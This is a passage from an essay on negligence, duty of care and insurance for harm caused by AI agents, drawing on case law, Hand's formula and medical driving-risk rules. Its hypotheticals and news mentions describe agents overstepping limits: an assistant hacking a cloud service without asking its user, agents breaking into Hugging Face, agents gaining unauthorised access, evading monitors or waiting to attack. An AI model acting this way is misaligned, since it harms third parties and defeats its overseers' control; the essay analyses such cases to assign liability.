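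Even then, many agents will fall outside the article. It could cover a hospital's agent if it counts as a medical device or sorts emergency patients, but it would probably not cover a coding agent like the one PocketOS used. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short, at six months. After eight months with its scheduling agent, a hospital that kept logs only that long would have lost the first two months.

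Article 26 requires a hospital to report a serious incident to the provider and the authorities but not to other hospitals, which is a more important gap in the reporting rule. Those hospitals will learn of the danger only if the provider or the authorities pass the warning on, and until then they may have no constructive knowledge of it.

Breaking Article 26 would not automatically make a deployer liable to an injured person, but Gervais and Nay expect the Act's standards to influence what European courts regard as reasonable conduct. A hospital that saw signs of danger but did not suspend an agent would find it difficult to explain why.

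### How authorities divide responsibility

Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly about harm caused by an AI agent. The closest ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision about a chatbot that gave a bereaved passenger the wrong refund rules. Air Canada wrote those rules, so it could easily have compared the chatbot's answers with them. Lee and colleagues caution that the case was a simple consumer dispute about a misleading statement and does not bind American courts. The ruling offers little help with failures that the deployer had no practical way to check for.

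A Singapore case, *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), deals more directly with whose knowledge counts when software acts. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs traded at about 250 times the market price. The exchange's operator wanted to cancel the trades, arguing that the other side had known they were a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader seeing them would have recognised an obvious error.

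The programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, and the dispute was about contracts, not injuries. IMDA notes that the majority's approach is hard to apply to an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered, and that it might let the company controlling the agent disclaim liability. The dissent's approach fits agents better because it measures the outcome against what a competent person would have noticed, but IMDA warns that it would make contracts less certain.

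The Singapore group tested negligence law on an invented case. Alice tells her AI agent to book a popular class at midnight and to ask her before doing anything drastic. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it, causing further disruption and exposing other people's data. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her, but judged that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

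The group thought the model's developer might be expected to train it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and the assistant's maker to test for such behavior and provide a way to supervise it. Alice would only have to do what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Watching the agent constantly would defeat the purpose of having one. The group also accepted that the hack might still happen even if everyone took reasonable care. Most members thought existing law could deal with many cases involving agents, but they did not agree on who should bear the loss from such a hack.

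Members suggested that hacking was an abnormal escalation for an assistant meant for daily chores, which might make the harm too remote for liability. The paper appeared in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack happened under very different conditions, so Alice could still reasonably be surprised if her assistant did something similar. The company that sells the assistant would find it harder to claim surprise, since it should follow such news and can test its product.

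Gervais and Nay similarly divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users and the "integrators" who build AI systems into a firm's work. They would also let courts draw an adverse inference, meaning an assumption against the defendant, when the defendant controlled an agent's deployment but cannot explain its behavior.

That would be harsh on a hospital that cannot inspect the model it rents. A court could limit the inference to records each defendant could have kept. It could hold missing permission settings, version numbers and alerts against the hospital, and missing test results and incident reports against the developer.

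## How the duty of care should grow with capability and scale

After a court decides what a hospital could have known about its scheduling agent, it must still decide how much the hospital should have done. American courts often start from United States v. Carroll Towing, a case about a barge.

On January 4, 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew moved mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

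In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Hand (1947) held that whether a barge owner was careless depends on how the burden of a precaution compares with the probability and size of the harm. A storm or a crowded harbor makes an accident more likely, so it calls for more care. But "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so Hand required an attendant only during daylight working hours, in a busy wartime harbor.

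The attendant's absence did not cause the barge to break loose, and the barge's owner recovered in full for the propeller damage. The owner lost a third of its compensation for the sinking because someone on board could have prevented it. Applied to AI agents, the decision means that reasonable care can include noticing a failure quickly and limiting the damage, even if the deployer could not have prevented the failure.

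### One agent in two settings

Suppose a doctor's office uses an agent to renew prescriptions. Once in a million renewals, the agent gets a dose wrong and does $100,000 of harm to a patient, so the expected harm is ten cents a renewal. The office handles 10,000 renewals a year, so its expected harm is $1,000 a year. An online clinic runs the same agent for a million users, who each renew ten prescriptions a year. The clinic should expect about ten injuries and $1 million of harm a year.

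The table shows the effect of each of three precautions on its own. Having a nurse review every renewal would catch nearly all the errors, and each of the other two would prevent half.

| Precaution | Yearly cost and harm prevented, office | Yearly cost and harm prevented, online clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's review, $2 a renewal | $20,000 to prevent $1,000 | $20 million to prevent $1 million |
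| Automatic dose check, 2 cents a renewal | $200 to prevent $500 | $200,000 to prevent $500,000 |
| Yearly testing program, $200,000 | $200,000 to prevent $500 | $200,000 to prevent $500,000 |

Both should install the automatic check, and neither has to pay for the nurse. The cost and benefit of these two precautions grow together as the number of users rises, so that number doesn't affect whether either precaution is required. The testing program costs the same however many people use the agent, but it prevents more harm when there are more users. Only the online clinic has to pay for it, because the tests would prevent another $250,000 of harm there even with the automatic check in place.

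In general, suppose a precaution costs *F* once and *c* on every run, and lowers the chance of a loss *L* by *d* on each of *n* runs. The duty of care requires the precaution when *F*/*n* + *c* < *dL*. As *n* increases, *F*/*n* shrinks and the other terms stay the same. In this example, the testing program becomes worthwhile at four million renewals a year.

Scale is therefore a good reason to invest in research, testing and better monitoring, but not in itself a reason to have a person approve every action. Scale also means a large deployer cannot defend itself by showing it spent as much per patient as a careful small deployer. The office can still ask its supplier whether anyone has done the tests.

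Scale can also make a single accident larger. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that if only a few developers supply the leading models, many applications may fail together. If an update made the prescription agent get one dose in 1,000 wrong, and the online clinic's staff took a day to notice, about 27 patients would receive a wrong dose. If the clinic had given the update to a tenth of its users first, about three would. The office cannot stage an update like this, so it depends on its supplier to do so.

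### The risk that licensing authorities accept from drivers

Licensing authorities already expect more of drivers who could do more harm. Canadian cardiologists use a formula to estimate the yearly risk that a driver with heart disease poses to other people. *The Canadian Risk of Harm Formula*, from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, shows how the formula is derived. It multiplies the share of time spent driving by a factor for the type of vehicle, the yearly chance of sudden incapacity, and the chance that such an incapacity injures or kills someone else.

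| Factor | Heavy-truck driver | Private motorist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent driving | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Type of vehicle | 1 | 0.28 |
| Yearly chance of sudden incapacity | 0.01 | 0.223 |
| Chance that an incapacity harms someone else | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Yearly risk to others | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The cardiologists started from Canadian guidelines, which already let some truck drivers return to work three months after a heart attack if they did well on medical tests. The best available data put such a driver's yearly risk of incapacity at at least about 1 percent. Multiplying the factors gives a yearly risk to others of 1 in 20,000, which the cardiologists took as the level Canadians accept. They then calculated that a private motorist would be equally dangerous with a yearly risk of incapacity of 0.00005 ÷ (0.04 × 0.28 × 0.02), or about 22 percent.

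Most of the inputs are rough. Fewer than 2 percent of reported blackouts and sudden deaths at the wheel hurt anyone else, so the cardiologists used 2 percent for every driver. Professional drivers were involved in about 2 percent of all accidents but 7.2 percent of fatal ones, and dividing 2 by 7.2 gives the 0.28 for a private car. That calculation compares professional drivers with all drivers. Comparing them only with non-professional drivers gives about 0.26, which would raise the motorist's limit to about 24 percent.

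The benchmark is a bigger problem. The Canadian Cardiovascular Society's *Assessment of the Cardiac Patient for Fitness to Drive and Fly* (2003) calls it "arbitrary" and says it rests only on what had been acceptable historically. The society's *Syncope*, part of its 2023 guidelines, traces the assumptions to Ontario driving data from the 1980s and estimates that the public tolerates a risk about 15 times higher. The society still uses the formula as its main tool, according to *Canadian Cardiovascular Society Issues Updated Guidelines* (2024).

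Britain also sets two limits on a driver's yearly risk of a sudden disabling event. DVLA's *Assessing fitness to drive* (2025), the licensing agency's guide for doctors, gives them as 20 percent for cars and motorcycles and 2 percent for large lorries and buses. It explains that the second group drive bigger vehicles and spend longer at the wheel. Under the Canadian formula, a lorry driver at the British limit poses a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and a car driver about 1 in 22,000, so Britain accepts about twice as much risk from the lorry driver.

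*External Validation of a Prognostic Model for Seizure Recurrence* finds that the risk of another seizure generally falls below 20 percent within six months of a first. But according to the British government's *Epilepsy and driving*, a person who has had more than one seizure and wants to drive a bus must have gone ten years without a seizure or epilepsy medicine, and have a risk below 2 percent. A person with a 10 percent risk may be fit to drive a car but not a bus.

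### Applying the formula to agents

Each factor has a rough counterpart for an AI agent:

| Factor for a driver | Counterpart for an agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the wheel | Number of runs | A driver can drive only one vehicle at a time. A firm can run a million copies of an agent. |
| Type of vehicle | What the agent can reach and do | A car cannot become a truck. An agent may gain access that nobody gave it. |
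| Chance of incapacity | Failure rate | Doctors can study seizures in large, stable populations. An agent's failure rate may change with an update, and attackers may raise it deliberately. |
| Chance that an incapacity harms someone | Chance that a failure does harm before anyone stops it | An unconscious driver stops steering. A failing agent may keep working skilfully towards the wrong end. |

Comparing the risks of two agents is useful even without exact figures. Suppose one agent drafts letters for a clerk to check, and another sends instructions straight to nurses. The second runs ten times as often, does 20 times as much harm when it fails, and is five times as likely to do that harm before anyone notices. To pose the same yearly risk, it must fail 1,000 times less often per run.

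Multiplying the factors works best when they don't affect one another. This is roughly true for drivers, since a driver's heart condition has no effect on the truck's weight. But the ability that lets an AI agent reach more systems may also help it get around the monitor, so two factors can grow at once.

It is harder to decide whether a limit should apply to each copy of an agent or to all copies together. A million motorists at the Canadian limit would kill or injure about 50 other people a year, but each motorist could defend driving much as each of the 5,000 cricket clubs could defend playing. A company with a million users can protect them all with one repair to the model, so it is more like a cricket association that knows of a cheap precaution for every ground.

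Canada's method of choosing a benchmark would not work for agents either. It relied on an accepted practice of letting certain truck drivers back on the road, and there is no settled record of how much risk the public accepts from AI agents. Using current industry practice as the standard would let companies set their own limit. A court using Hand's formula can avoid this by comparing the cost of precautions with the harm they prevent.

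Medical rules for drivers suggest that deployers can limit an agent's use when they cannot fix a fault. Saskatchewan allowed people with some medical conditions to drive only in limited circumstances, and the Canadian Cardiovascular Society reports that at-fault accidents fell 12.8 percent after the program began. A hospital could similarly let an agent schedule routine operations while a person handles emergencies.

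### Why a better agent may need more care

A more capable agent may fail less often and still be more dangerous. Suppose a hospital's old filing agent makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 1,000, at an average cost of $100. Its replacement does so in one task out of 100,000, but because it can change settings across the whole network, its average failure costs $50,000. Expected harm rises from 10 cents to 50 cents a task. A precaution that prevents every failure and costs 20 cents a task is therefore worth buying for the new agent, though it wasn't for the old one.

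Weil and colleagues expect harm from a lack of ability to become rarer and less severe as models improve, unless firms give agents difficult work faster than the agents get better at it. They think harm from misalignment may grow, because developers have so far improved capabilities faster than alignment. Ramakrishnan writes that releasing a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own "demands greater caution, and a stronger justification" than releasing one that only finds flaws in software. A court applying negligence can consider such differences without deciding exactly which abilities are abnormally dangerous.

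There are two opposing views of how an agent's capability affects what its deployer can be expected to foresee. In one view, a deployer must anticipate more from a more capable agent, because a firm that chooses an agent for its skill at solving problems knows that the agent may also find a way around a restriction. In the other, each new ability adds possible ways of doing harm, which makes it harder for the firm to predict what will happen.

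Both views are partly right, because a firm can know more about the general danger while knowing less about the next incident. The second view is a good defense against a claim that the firm failed to block a particular route nobody had thought of, but a poor one against a claim that it failed to take a general precaution, such as keeping a separate backup.

A firm that is uncertain about its agent's failure rate should not assume a low one, but should use the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, in Hand's formula. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a new agent fails dangerously once in a million runs, and a 10 percent chance that it does so once in 10,000. The weighted average is about one in 92,000, which is nearly 11 times the rate the firm considers most likely.

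This has a limit, because someone can always imagine a terrible outcome and attach a small probability to it. A firm should not have to act on a guess without evidence. But if tests or incidents involving similar agents support the higher rate, the firm cannot ignore it merely because its own agent is new. Capability also increases the benefits of using an agent, as when a hacking agent finds flaws before criminals do, and these benefits count when a court considers whether a restriction would be too burdensome.

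Pinsent Masons takes the English legal statement to mean that more autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely. The statement also treats supervision as a factor, so it does not rule out excusing the developer of a highly autonomous agent that was well supervised. The taskforce also thinks a court could reduce the compensation of a business that ignored the system's warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared. Greater autonomy may therefore increase the developer's responsibility without removing the deployer's.

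The standard of care should also rise as safeguards become cheaper. In an interview for Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior compares this stage of AI to the early years of cars, before seat belts and airbags. A deployer that had no practical way to monitor its agents one year may be careless to leave them unmonitored the next, even if the agents have not changed.

### Harm too large to compensate

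The factory that could not pay for a $10 million accident had too little reason to be careful, and even a very rich company has too little reason if the possible harm is large enough. Weil's Noema article *Your AI Breaks It?* considers an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and insurance, and its system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. If each death is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so skipping it would be negligent. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution would save it only $5 million a year in expected damages.

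Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes to "pull forward" the expected harm that courts could never make a company pay for. Courts would add that expected harm, as punitive damages, to awards in smaller cases that arise from related dangers.

In a simplified example, suppose the developer's system also causes one small accident every ten years, and the same precaution would halve the chance of both kinds of accident. The company would escape paying for about $990 million of expected harm a year, so a court would add $9.9 billion to the award for each small accident. The precaution would then save the company about $500 million a year, giving it good reason to spend the $50 million.

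The scheme depends on small accidents happening often enough. If they happened only once in 200 years, the extra award would have to be $198 billion, which the company could not pay. Weil accepts this limit and says that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If an agent behaved perfectly until it could do enormous damage and then attacked, courts would have no earlier case in which to act.

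A company might also prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. In a forum discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could encourage companies to eliminate warning shots in this way. Weil would therefore make the extra damages depend heavily on how much reducing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This is sensible in principle, but judges would have to estimate a relationship that AI researchers do not yet understand well. Anthropic's experience with its blackmail test shows that a model can improve on a narrow problem without behaving better more broadly.

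The size of the awards is another problem. If the small accident did $1 million of harm, punitive damages of $9.9 billion would be 9,900 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

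Ramakrishnan objects to relying on liability for a different reason. Developers are often the only ones who can discover new dangers in their models, and the prospect of being sued discourages them from looking and from publishing what they find. Mandatory reporting may also discourage drivers with epilepsy from disclosing seizures. In a survey that the Canadian Cardiovascular Society cites, 96 percent of patients who drove said they would tell their doctor about a new seizure, but only 72 percent would if doctors had to report unfit drivers. Very large punitive awards could have a similar effect on developers.

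Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks properly before an accident happens. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the idea that liability should only fill gaps until such regulation arrives. Weil's case is strongest where a developer understands its risks better than any regulator and can afford to pay for the harm they cause. The case for advance inspection is stronger for dangers that produce no small accidents before a large one. Neither argument matters much for a hospital with a scheduling agent, because ordinary damages and insurance can cover the worst accidents the agent could cause.

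### Insurance

Insurance can make a deployer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Weil and colleagues suggest that insurers could charge lower premiums to firms that meet safety standards, as car insurers do for careful drivers. In a 2026 talk at Harvard, Weil was to outline a scheme that would require AI companies to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grew. This would resemble the stricter medical limits for truck drivers, but it would regulate a company's ability to pay rather than its fitness to operate.

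Shared models make this kind of insurance difficult. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year and will very rarely face more than 20. If all the clinics use one model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average annual payout is the same, but the bad year would bankrupt a small insurer.

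One response is to exclude AI losses from policies. Most existing policies neither include nor exclude them explicitly, which insurers call "silent AI". Douglas reports that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI risks is in silent cover. Because AI has so many uses, Lior, who advises an insurer, does not expect the broad exclusions that were common in the early years of cyber insurance, and thinks insurers could adapt existing policies instead. The industry is divided, and Lior expects it to change its policies only after a large loss.

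Exclusions would protect insurers from risks they cannot price and might make some firms reconsider a dangerous use of AI. But they could leave injured patients with a claim against a clinic that cannot pay. Like contract terms that warn of "unexpected actions", they would also give deployers little useful warning.

If every deployer must buy insurance, insurers that cannot estimate the risk may charge careful and careless firms the same high price, and small clinics may have to give up useful agents. A requirement limited to uses that can seriously injure people would be easier to defend. An insurer that covers such a use has a reason to ask whether a hospital keeps a separate backup and who checks the surgery list, and to charge more if the answers are bad.
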